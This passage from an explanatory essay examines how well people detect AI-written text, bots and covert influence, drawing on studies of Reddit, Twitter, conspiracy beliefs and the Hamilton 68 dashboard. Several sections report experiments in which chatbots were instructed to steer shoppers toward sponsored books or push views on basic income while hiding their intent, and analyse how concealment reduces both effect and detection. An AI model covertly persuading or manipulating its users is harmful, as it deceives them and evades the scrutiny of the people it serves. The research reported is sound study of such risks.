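Some people are very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, paid people to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI, came from a human or an AI. Those who seldom used chatbots did little better than guessing. But the majority vote of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. The group still recognised AI articles that had been paraphrased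 or rewritten to sound human. These practised readers relied on typical AI vocabulary and on how formal, original and clear the writing was.

The group caught almost all the AI articles and raised almost no false alarms, which is a real gain in sensitivity. The skill came from practice rather than suspicion. A few practised readers on r/ChangeMyView might well have recognised the accounts, but they would have been judging comments of about 226 words, without four colleagues to outvote their mistakes.

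Such readers would still face the problem of base rates. In the earlier example of a million accounts, even a false alarm rate of about 0.06% left half the accusations wrong, and a test with 150 human articles can't establish a rate that low. Many honest people also use AI to write or translate, so a practised reader could correctly identify a comment as AI-written but mistake it for part of a covert operation.

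AI conversation partners can be harder to recognise. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. With the same instruction, they picked Llama 3.1, one of the models used in the Zurich experiment, 56% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time without the persona, so much of its success came from that instruction.

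The participants knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine, which made their task much easier than a forum reader's. Even so, most chose wrongly when GPT-4.5 had a persona. The two experiments used different judges and different material, and neither shows how a practised reader would do against a well-instructed persona in a short exchange. More capable models have also since replaced the ones used in both experiments.

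### Sponsored books

Recognising a machine doesn't help people detect its influence when they already know they are talking to one. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether shoppers notice that a chatbot is steering them. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The system randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" for each shopper, so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

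One group used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the first chatbot group, sponsored books also came first, but the chatbot described all the books neutrally. In the second, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third group faced the same persuasion but saw "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning that the chatbot would promote some products. In the fourth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people and hide that it was doing so.

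Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Anyone who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of named products that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
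| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The last column combines the two before it. A participant who named two products, one of them sponsored, scored 50%, and a participant who reported no bias scored zero. The persuasion group's 17.9% is therefore an average score, not the share of people who worked out what was happening. It is low mainly because 78% of the group reported no bias.

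Lack of experience with AI can't explain this, because about three quarters of the participants used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Regular use may teach people to recognize AI prose but not to know which books a chatbot has reason to praise.

Shoppers could see the chatbot's bias on the screen, but only by comparing descriptions. Salvi and colleagues found that descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The chatbot connected sponsored books to the shopper's tastes far more often and added more caveats to the others. Sponsored books sold best in conversations where the chatbot hedged about the other books or described them flatly. A shopper who reads a dull description of a book has no obvious reason to suspect the chatbot made it dull on purpose.

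### How useful the shoppers' reports would be

These results partly support the view that suspicion works as a public alarm. Most people missed the persuasion, but those who reported it usually named the right products. The alarm can work even if only some people notice. If 1,000 people used the persuading chatbot, about 223 would report bias, and four fifths of the products they named would be sponsored.

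The names might be even more useful in a real campaign. The researchers drew the sponsored books separately for each shopper, but a real sponsor would pay to promote the same product in many conversations. That product's name would then appear repeatedly in the reports, although the names of popular products would too.

The placement-only groups are a problem for this argument. About 11% of people in those groups also reported bias, and their reports were nearly useless for identifying sponsored products. In the search group, 24.4% of the products they named were sponsored, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance. The figure was somewhat better in the neutral chat group, at 37.6%, but it comes from only 43 people. The system had put sponsored products first, so these reports were not strictly false alarms. But the placement barely changed what people chose,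 and most people who reported bias pointed to the wrong books.

The neutral chat group gives a rough idea of how often people complain when a chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. If we treat its 10.7% as the false alarm rate and the persuasion group's 22.3% as the hit rate, d′ is about 0.5. For the chatbot that hid its intent, d′ is about 0.2, and the difference between its report rate and the neutral group's could easily be due to chance. The cautious public in the earlier example had a d′ of 1.5.

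Suppose one chatbot in a hundred is steering people in this way, and all chatbots have the same number of users. Of 100,000 people, the 1,000 using a steering chatbot would make 223 reports of bias, and the other 99,000 would make about 10,600. Only about 2% of the reports would be about a chatbot that was steering its users.

Someone who sorted the reports by chatbot could do much better. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment was large enough to distinguish a chatbot that 22% of users call biased from others at 11%. It was too small to distinguish 14.6% from 10.7%, but a regulator with several thousand answers about each chatbot probably could. The alarm would then depend on an organisation that collects reports and knows the normal rate of complaint, since a shopper who posts a single accusation online has no such data.

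Real shoppers would also report bias less often, because most people who use a chatbot are never asked about it. The participants answered a direct question about bias minutes after choosing a book.

The labels and warning raised reports of bias to 39.9%, but Salvi and colleagues did not give the same warning to a group whose chatbot was neutral. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how many of the extra reports came from better judgement and how many from a greater readiness to complain. The labels also gave participants the answer, so the 87.3% accuracy of the names is weak evidence of what a warning could do alone.

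The labels and warning also didn't protect people much. Of the warned shoppers, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2%, and the drop was not statistically significant. People cared somewhat more once they knew the full story. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the researchers repeated the offer after explaining the experiment. The share who kept the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4% in the persuasion group, and by about as much in the group that had seen the labels all along.

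### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Shopping for one book takes minutes, so people have little time to grow suspicious. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument about universal basic income moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations. They also asked whether people had noticed.

The 3,160 participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks to get familiar with it. The researchers then switched some of them to the covert version, which mentioned basic income at most once per conversation and only where the subject came up naturally. To keep the arguments inconspicuous, another model checked each one and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

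The participants were slightly more suspicious than people who had the ordinary chatbot. They agreed more strongly that their chatbot was "trying to persuade" them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). Other participants instead had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and their ratings of whether it was trying to persuade them were 1.55 standard deviations higher than those of people who chatted about autumn.

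These differences can be interpreted like d′. If the ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen user of the covert chatbot would be more suspicious than a randomly chosen user of the ordinary version about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. For the open conversation, the figure would be about 86%.

The covert result is an average that includes people who had nothing to notice, because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to about 40% of the group. If the whole increase in suspicion came from the other 60%, their suspicion rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is still small. Ordinary users, who have not agreed to join a study, might notice even less.

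Suspicion had some effect on how people saw the product. Users of the covert version were a little less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it. They did not trust it any less and sent about as many messages as everyone else. But the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to keep chatting that a company's customers would not have.

### The trade-off between concealment and effect

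In both experiments, hiding the persuasion made it less effective and less noticeable by roughly the same proportion. In the bookshop, open persuasion raised purchases of sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points over neutral chat, and reports of bias by 11.7 points. When the chatbot hid its intent, the increases were 13.8 points (about 40% as large) and 4.0 points (about a third as large). In the experiment on basic income, the covert chatbot moved opinion about a tenth as much as the open conversation and raised suspicion about a twelfth as much.

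A company that hid its persuasion might therefore gain less safety than it expected. To sell as many extra books as the open chatbot, the concealing one would have to talk to about 2.5 times as many shoppers, and it would draw nearly as many extra reports in total. The company would still benefit, because those reports would be harder to pick out. Judging by the neutral group, about half of all reports of bias would have occurred anyway with open persuasion, compared with nearly three quarters with hidden intent. However, the concealing chatbot's small increase in reports is uncertain, and the true figure could be close to zero.

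The bookshop experiment also gives some idea of why hiding AI influence weakens it so much. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to be subtle, it treated the books more fairly. It largely stopped giving the other books flat descriptions, and the gap in length between sponsored and unsponsored descriptions shrank from 67 words to 29. It also appealed less often to the shopper's own tastes. The differences in tactics accounted for more than half of the lost effect.

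The basic income experiment faced another obstacle because people rarely talk to a chatbot about any particular policy. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to start a conversation. The share rose to 60%, but basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. When it did, the sentences naming it ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to bring up basic income were no more persuaded than others.

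An earlier test on the same platform shows how much the lack of openings matters. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and gave half of them a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. Compared with a balanced version, the hidden instructions moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, but by nine weeks the effect was too small to detect. The chatbot's aim stayed secret throughout, so secrecy doesn't always make persuasion weak. A company could have more effect by waiting for people to raise the subject themselves. Few people may raise politics, though. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

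The size of the trade-off could also differ for another subject or company. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, or skew the sources it searches, and might get a larger effect without raising more suspicion. Customers of an established chatbot may trust it more than the participants trusted one they had used for a month.

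The trade-off hardly applies to the accounts on r/ChangeMyView, because the forum exists for argument and a forceful comment there looked normal. Concealing that a machine was writing may even have helped them, since a personal story is more persuasive when readers think it happened to someone. Replies from a model trained to match the forum's style earned only half as many deltas as the others. This is weak evidence that blending in makes replies less persuasive, because the others came from a different model and nobody measured whether readers found the style-matched replies harder to recognise as AI.

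Most covert influence operations are more like the Reddit accounts than a biased chatbot, since their invented people can also argue openly. For chatbots, Velez and colleagues suggest regular audits, in which outsiders ask the same questions over time and look for changes in the answers. Auditors can do this without suspecting any particular reply, much as reporters did when they tested Grok under its successive prompts. But auditors can't make the same comparison for a network of fake people until someone has worked out which accounts belong to it.

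## Does suspicion sharpen judgement or only produce more accusations?

Suspicion could make people better at telling covert accounts from innocent ones, or only more willing to accuse, and they would catch more covert accounts either way. To separate the two effects, researchers need people to judge a mixture of covert and innocent accounts whose status the researchers already know. Records of public accusations rarely allow this, because nobody knows for certain which accused accounts were covert, and nobody recorded the accounts that people looked at but did not accuse.

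### Bot accusations on Twitter

Assenmacher and colleagues collected about 22 million English-language Twitter replies containing the word "bot", posted from April 2007 to December 2022. Two annotators labelled whether each of 2,000 replies accused another user of being a bot. The researchers then trained a language model on these labels, and it identified about 9 million accusations.

The target of an accusation was often unclear, so for some tests the researchers kept only the 309,107 replies with a phrase such as "you are a bot". They then looked up Botometer scores for the 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused this way.

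The meaning of "bot" as an accusation changed. Up to 2016, the words most closely associated with it included "software", "script" and "machine". People typically accused accounts that repeated greetings or sent stock replies to customer complaints. From 2017 the associated words included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and later "russian" and "chinese". In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations were about politics. Most of the other seven were people calling each other bots. The accusations also became more abusive, while ordinary replies on Twitter did not.

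Accounts accused from 2017 onwards had much lower Botometer scores than accounts accused earlier, meaning they looked more human. The number of accusers also became almost useless as evidence. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to have somewhat higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match), but afterwards the correlation was only 0.08. This is a problem for the alarm view, on which many people's suspicions should be more reliable than one person's.

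Missing accounts could distort these results. In about 37% of the direct accusations, the accused account or its post had disappeared by the time the researchers collected the data. Twitter probably removed many obvious bots, which would make the surviving accounts look more human. But older bots had more time to disappear than recent ones, so deletions don't easily explain why the scores fell.

Botometer can also be wrong. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, explain that its score is the share of the tool's decision trees that classify an account as a bot, not the probability that the account is one. The tool is less accurate on accounts unlike those in its training data, and it can miss coordinated accounts that look normal individually. A low score is therefore better evidence against automation than against covert influence.

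The study can't measure sensitivity or threshold because it has no record of the accounts that people considered but did not accuse. A lower threshold could explain both the rise in accusations and the fall in bot scores, but so could a drop in sensitivity as people increasingly used "bot" as an insult. The change in vocabulary suggests that insults account for at least part of these changes.

People who checked accounts privately seem to have done better. In Elmas's Botometer logs, accounts that several people checked were more likely to look like bots. The two studies measured different things, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a private check can't embarrass an opponent, so the main reasons to make one are curiosity or real suspicion.

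### Partisan bias

People can be tempted to suspect their political opponents. Assenmacher and colleagues used the accounts people followed to estimate the politics of accuser and accused in 2,670 American bot accusations. In most cases, a left-leaning user accused a right-leaning one. People on the left also accused each other fairly often, while people on the right seldom did. This pattern doesn't show which side was more biased, since it could also arise if there were more right-leaning bots or more left-leaning people on Twitter.

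Experiments avoid this problem by showing everyone the same accounts. In 2021, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues asked people to tell human Twitter users from partisan bots the researchers had created. They expected participants to see accounts they disagreed with as bots. According to Assenmacher and colleagues, the more experienced Twitter users did this, but the main group did not. Wischnewski and colleagues suspected that the experienced users were calling accounts bots to express disagreement. If so, familiarity with the idea of bots made their answers less accurate.

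In another 2021 experiment, by Harry Yan and three colleagues, Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots. Democrats seem to have needed less evidence than Republicans before calling a conservative account a bot, which would produce both errors.

When people suspect political opponents more readily than allies, operators benefit from posing as members of their audience's side, as the Internet Research Agency did with both conservatives and Black activists. The people who see most of the operation's posts are then the least inclined to suspect it. Their opponents may suspect the fake accounts, but they will also suspect many real people with the same views.

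### Accusations of writing with AI

Accusations of writing with AI are easier to study, because researchers can use texts whose authors they know. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments with 940 participants in all. Each participant read four press releases, all written by people, and rated how likely it was that AI had written them. The researchers told participants that the texts came from freelance writers who might have used AI.

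Participants judged between 35% and 42% of the texts to be AI-generated, depending on the supposed writer's gender, race or nationality. All of these judgements were false alarms. The experiments show that participants had a low threshold for judging a text to be AI-generated, but not how many AI texts they would have caught. The false-alarm rate might have been lower without the hint about AI.

The researchers had also edited half the texts to include the wordy phrases and rare words that people associate with AI, changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers", for example. These edits generally made participants more suspicious, so participants were responding to misleading clues.

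Participants judged writers more harshly when they suspected AI. They rated their willingness to hire a freelancer at 70 to 80 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they were sure AI had. Some of that gap may reflect readers being quicker to suspect AI when they disliked a text. Participants suspected men more often than women, and writers with East Asian names and photographs more often than white Americans, though the second difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for writing style. Suspicion did not differ significantly between Black and white writers.

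Accusers outside the laboratory also seem to use the wrong clues. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) covers 25 million comments posted on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News between 2023 and 2026. Its central test compared comments that drew an accusation of AI use with similar comments that did not. Features that statistically separate AI prose from human prose did not predict which human comments drew accusations.

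The same analysis found that the share of accusations that used insulting labels had risen more than tenfold by the end of the period. "Slop" accounted for 94% of those labels. Older words for fakery, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no such rise, so the trend doesn't simply reflect a general rise in suspicion. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* concludes that the accusations mostly serve to police what counts as authentic, as the word "bot" had come to do on Twitter.

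Some honest people write in a way that invites suspicion. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Jenny Campbell, who answered a mental health question on Reddit using a formula she had learned: affirm, work through the problem, then affirm again. Someone accused her of being a chatbot. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic student whose professor falsely accused her. The student thought her "formulaic" style might resemble AI writing. These cases illustrate why a regular structure is poor evidence of AI, though they don't show how often autistic people face such accusations.

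At least some texts contained better evidence. The experienced ChatGPT users whom Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested knew which features to look for. A merely suspicious reader may examine the text just as closely but focus on the wrong features.

### Trust and lie detection

The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that distrustful people are probably easier to fool than trusting people, contrary to a common assumption. In his experiments in the 1990s, people with high general trust, who think most people are trustworthy, were better at predicting whether a particular stranger would cooperate or cheat. They also reacted more strongly to signs that someone was untrustworthy.

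Yamagishi explained this as a matter of skill and practice. People who can recognise a cheat can risk trusting strangers, and they learn more from each new dealing. Others protect themselves by habitually suspecting and avoiding strangers, so they seldom find out whether their suspicions were right and may remain poor judges.

Nancy Carter and Mark Weber tested a similar idea in 2010 with videos of job interviews in which some of the candidates lied. High trusters were better at spotting the liars than low trusters, though most people expected the opposite. The experiment was small, and it measured existing differences between people, so it doesn't show that becoming more trusting would improve anyone's judgement. Trust might also help less online, where a reader can't watch a face or ask a follow-up question.

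In 2011, Rachel Kim and Timothy Levine tested suspicion more directly by making participants suspicious to different degrees before asking them to judge whether people were lying. Suspicion made participants call more statements lies. They caught more of the real lies but also disbelieved more truthful people, as we would expect if suspicion lowered their threshold for calling a statement a lie.

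Most people are poor at telling lies from true statements. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly identified about 47% of lies and wrongly called about 39% of true statements lies. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2. If suspicion only lowered people's threshold for calling a statement a lie, people who caught 67% of lies would also disbelieve about 59% of true statements.

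### Real and invented conspiracies

Psychologists have mostly tested belief in unsupported or false conspiracy theories, so a participant who rejects every theory gets the same score as one who weighs the evidence for each, as particularists recommend. Robson, Martire and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* by mixing unsupported theories with historically documented conspiracies.

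In their first study, 247 people rated 16 claims about documented conspiracies and 16 unsupported conspiracy claims from 0 (completely false) to 9 (completely true). The documented conspiracies received an average rating of 4.47 and the unsupported ones 3.54. These averages don't represent the public, because the researchers had used earlier answers to recruit plenty of people who believed implausible claims. Participants who believed more of the documented conspiracies also tended to believe more of the unsupported ones (a correlation of 0.69).

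Robson and colleagues measured sensitivity with a score equivalent to the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen documented conspiracy above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the average participant scored 0.58. If belief in each kind of claim follows a bell curve, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. They measured readiness to answer "true" separately, and people who answered "true" more readily were somewhat worse at telling the two kinds apart (a correlation of −0.24).

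Across three studies, people with a stronger conspiracy mentality were worse at telling documented conspiracies from unsupported ones. People who trusted experts more were better at it. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that being generally ready to suspect plots trains people to recognise them.

Robson and colleagues compared good judges with "Indiscriminate Believers", who accepted most claims of both kinds, and "Indiscriminate Sceptics", who rejected most of them. The good judges did better than both groups on every test of general knowledge and reasoning.

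However, participants may have recognised the documented conspiracies from history lessons or the news, and general knowledge did predict better scores. Detecting a new covert operation requires noticing a cover-up before anyone has confirmed it, which is very different from recognising Watergate as real.

Marius Frenken and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a country and asking people about plausible and implausible conspiracies there. According to Robson and colleagues, less reflective participants believed more of the implausible theories than everyone else did, but about as many of the plausible ones. People with a strong conspiracy mentality were more inclined to believe both kinds. They also continued to find theories plausible after seeing strong evidence against those theories, so they were slow to correct false alarms.

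People with little conspiracy mentality tend to make the opposite mistake and reject warranted claims. Robson and colleagues cite work by Tagand and colleagues in which such people told warranted claims from unwarranted ones more accurately, but had a higher threshold for accepting either. They would make few false accusations about covert influence, but they might also dismiss a real campaign when the evidence was still thin.

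All of these studies depend on a reliable way to sort the claims. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* points out that finding the truth about an alleged conspiracy is complicated and sometimes impossible. An unsupported theory could turn out to be true, and believers whom the researchers marked wrong would then have been right.

Training people to doubt conspiracy theories could easily make them doubt real conspiracies too. Suppose people start by accepting 40% of unsupported theories and, with a d′ of 0.3, about 52% of documented conspiracies. If training only made them harder to convince, so that they accepted 20% of the unsupported theories, they would accept only about 29% of the documented conspiracies.

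Arguing about the evidence for specific conspiracy theories may weaken belief in false ones without weakening belief in true ones. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to change their minds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot did not significantly reduce belief among the few people who had chosen a conspiracy that really happened. However, the participants had a well-informed opponent and did not have to find the evidence themselves.

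### Warnings and media-literacy training

Governments and platforms often try to make people more careful by warning them about misinformation. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues published experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tested fact-checks, tips on how to judge news, and media coverage of misinformation. All three reduced people's belief in false statements, but also in true ones.

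This looks like a change in threshold, but sensitivity may have changed too. A warning that lowers belief in false statements much more than belief in true ones improves people's ability to separate them. Researchers need to test both kinds of statement to see the benefit of less belief in false ones and the harm of less belief in true ones.

Even a warning that improves sensitivity can lead people to reject more true information than false, because most of what they read is true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles are false. If a warning makes readers reject an extra 10% of the false articles and an extra 3% of the true ones, they will reject 5 more false articles and about 28 more true ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if each false article does enough harm.

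Researchers have argued about the same distinction in "inoculation" games, which teach players common manipulation tricks by having them use the tricks. In *Bad News*, players build an audience by spreading false stories. Early studies reported that players got better at spotting manipulation. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection methods to reanalyse several studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They concluded that players had become more inclined to call any news item false, but no better at telling false items from true ones.

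Researchers who had helped develop the games replied with new evidence. Johannes Leder, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding an exercise with feedback improved players' ability to separate reliable from unreliable items. More recently, Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, combined 33 inoculation experiments and found that the training improved this ability without making people more sceptical overall.

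The newer results mean that inoculation can do more than make people quicker to suspect manipulation, although early versions of the games may have done little else. But these results concern headlines and posts with recognisable tricks, such as emotional language or false experts. Someone trained to spot such tricks would have little reason to suspect a covert account that shares accurate news in calm prose.

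### Practice with feedback

Practice alone doesn't seem to make people good judges of bots. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, participants judged 20 profiles without feedback. Those who were more confident before the task were slightly more accurate, but their confidence explained less than 1% of the differences in accuracy. Confidence after the task did not predict accuracy, and people whose confidence had grown did somewhat worse than others.

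The task did increase the share of participants who wanted the strictest rules against bots, from 27.1% to 38.6%. Both before and after the task, participants thought that bots influenced other people more than themselves.

Feedback had a clearer effect in a year-long experiment at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. In *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff (2024) studied messages that look like ordinary professional networking but are meant to extract sensitive information. All 72 participants read slides about warning signs such as excessive flattery, urgency and requests to move to a private messaging app. Over about five weeks, half then received realistic messages, some malicious and some harmless, and learned which they had judged correctly.

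Over the next 12 months, when both groups thought the study was over, the researchers sent them 12 malicious messages and 5 harmless ones. Employees who had practised reported 54.7% of the malicious messages, compared with 31.0% for those who had only read the slides. The employees who had practised also reported more of the harmless messages (20.0% compared with 8.3%).

The usual formula for d′, applied to the groups' average hit and false alarm rates, gives a sensitivity of about 1.0 for the practice group and 0.9 for the slides group, so most of the practice group's extra hits would come from a lower threshold for reporting. Caputo and colleagues give a larger difference, 1.39 against 1.02, but they multiplied each person's hit and false alarm rates by the shares of malicious and harmless messages in the test before applying the formula. With that method, an employee who reported every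 message would score 1.08 despite being unable to tell the two kinds apart.

This result depends heavily on the last of the five harmless messages, which nearly half the practice group reported, compared with a fifth of the slides group. Without that message, the usual formula gives about 1.4 for the practice group and 1.1 for the slides group. Practice may well have improved people's judgement, but five harmless messages are too few to measure the improvement reliably.

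MITRE could still benefit from a lower threshold for reporting, because its security staff check the reports and a false alarm is little trouble for them. Caputo and colleagues mention an earlier MITRE study in which only 35% of employees told the organisation after a foreign adversary had unmistakably approached them on LinkedIn. When people report too little, making them more willing to report can help even if their judgement doesn't improve.

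An experiment with AI-generated faces gives stronger evidence that training can raise sensitivity. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary people and "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Participants judged 80 real faces and 80 made by StyleGAN3, an image generator. Some first trained for about five minutes, seeing typical flaws, such as a misplaced tooth or an odd hairline, and practising on up to 20 faces with feedback.

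The table shows the results of both training experiments. The false alarm rates for the faces are estimates calculated from the average sensitivity and bias scores. The d′ values for the MITRE employees come from the usual formula and include all five harmless messages.

| Group | Real cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE employees, slides only (Caputo and colleagues) | 31.0% | 8.3% | about 0.9 |
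| MITRE employees, slides and practice | 54.7% | 20.0% | about 1.0 |
| Ordinary people, untrained (Gray and colleagues) | 31% | about 46% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | about 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | about 37% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | about 36% | 0.74 |

Trained super-recognizers caught many more AI faces than untrained ones, with almost no change in false alarms. Training improved ordinary people's accuracy only from below chance to about chance. Without it, they found the AI faces more convincing than the real ones. Training also removed a tendency in both groups to call faces real, so it changed how readily people called a face fake as well as how well they told fake from real.

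A second experiment ruled out the threshold as the explanation. Participants saw a real face and an AI face side by side and had to choose the AI one, so being more suspicious of everything could not help. Among super-recognizers, accuracy was 64% with training and 54% without. Among ordinary people, it was 48% with training and 42% without. The trained and untrained groups were different people, and the trained ones took longer over each choice, so extra care may explain part of the gain.

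This kind of training works only while fakes still contain the flaws it teaches people to spot. Gray and colleagues relied on visible errors, and newer image generators make fewer of them. Someone trained on older errors could keep trusting those clues after operators had eliminated them, and would then need new examples and feedback.

Suspicion is therefore most likely to improve judgement when it is limited to one type of deception, uses clues that separate fake cases from innocent ones, and comes with regular feedback on past mistakes. Linvill, who has studied covert networks for years, had this kind of suspicion about the accounts posing as British citizens.

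Ordinary readers rarely get such feedback. Someone who calls a stranger a Russian agent will probably never learn whether it was true, and a denial could come from either an honest person or an operator. Botometer let users roughly check their suspicions, but such tools depend on data from the platform. Yang and colleagues report that Twitter ended free access to those data in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company.

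## When real people were taken for bots or foreign agents

In a few well-known cases, someone with better data later checked an accusation that people were bots or foreign agents. The accusers included senators, a member of the European Parliament and a television investor, and most had what looked like evidence.

### Hamilton 68

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of an American think tank called the German Marshall Fund, launched the website Hamilton 68. The site tracked just over 600 Twitter accounts and showed which hashtags, topics and links they were sharing most. The alliance presented it as a way to follow Russian influence operations, and many reporters and politicians treated it as a live display of what Russian bots were posting.

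The alliance never published the list of accounts, but it explained its method. Its analysts looked for networks of accounts that engaged with material from known Russian media and influence operations, and an algorithm then picked the most influential accounts in those networks. The German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes three kinds of user on the list. Russian government operations probably controlled some accounts. Others belonged to pro-Russian enthusiasts with few or no ties to the government. The rest belonged to very active users who had picked up Russian themes from the first two groups, perhaps without knowing it.

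An American who sincerely agreed with Russian state media could therefore end up on the list. The method measured what an account promoted, which is weak evidence of who runs it. The German Marshall Fund estimated that up to 2% of the accounts might not be relevant to influence operations. But the sincere American counted as relevant, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the accounts were Russian.

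The website also counted only the monitored accounts' use of a hashtag. If 300 of them and 300,000 other people used a hashtag, it could top the website's ranking even though the monitored accounts were only 0.1% of the hashtag's users.

In January 2018 Republicans were using #releasethememo to demand the release of Congressman Devin Nunes's classified memo about FBI surveillance. Two leading Democrats, Adam Schiff and Dianne Feinstein, wrote that accounts linked to Russian influence operations had given the hashtag their "immediate attention and assistance". Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that Russian agents had manipulated innocent Americans. According to The Washington Times (2023), a Twitter employee had tried to talk Blumenthal's staff out of this claim, because the company did not believe the accounts were bots.

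Twitter had also examined Hamilton 68 itself. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, wrote in an internal email that the site "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots". Roth wanted to say so publicly, but colleagues worried about antagonising the alliance, whose advisers included former senior officials, and Twitter kept quiet. The emails came out in January 2023 as part of the "Twitter Files", five years after the dispute over the memo. Only a selection was released, and The Washington Times, a conservative newspaper, presents them as proof of a partisan fable.

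The Alliance for Securing Democracy replies that journalists and lawmakers misread the site despite its repeated corrections. It had written at the time that some of the accounts were real users and that many were not in Russia. It had also told conservative outlets they were wrong to call a hashtag supporting the television host Laura Ingraham Russian in origin. On #releasethememo, the alliance points to data Twitter released about a year later, which showed that accounts Twitter tied to foreign operations had used the hashtag more than 5,000 times. But the alliance had itself concluded that Russian-linked accounts were probably "a very, very small percentage" of the activity. Schiff and Feinstein were probably right that Russian accounts had joined in, but anyone who concluded that Russia was behind the demand was wrong.

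The alliance's reply is fair about what it wrote, but its website made the mistake easy to make. The site ranked hashtags without showing their total use, and outsiders couldn't check the list of accounts because it was secret. Secrecy did protect the real people on the list from public accusation, which was one of the alliance's reasons for it. But conservatives as a group were harmed, because opponents could dismiss their demand as foreign. The emails later hurt researchers too, by giving their critics a real example of false attribution. The alliance closed the site in December 2018 and replaced it with one that follows only official and state-backed accounts.

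### Imitation Russians in Alabama

Jonathon Morgan, who had helped develop Hamilton 68, took part in a project whose members claimed to have faked Russian support for Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for an Alabama Senate seat. In October 2017, thousands of Twitter accounts that looked Russian suddenly began following Moore. The story reached the national news, and Moore's campaign blamed Democratic operatives.

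In December 2018 the *New York Times* obtained an internal report from a secret project to help Moore's Democratic opponent, Doug Jones. In it, the group behind the project claimed to have run "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" to make people think that a Russian botnet was promoting Moore. The group had also set up a Facebook page where they posed as conservative Alabamians and tried to divide Republican voters. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had provided about $100,000. He apologised and said he had not known how the group would use it. Morgan called the project a small experiment and said he did not recognise the claim about a botnet. The group may have exaggerated, as contractors often do when they describe their own influence.

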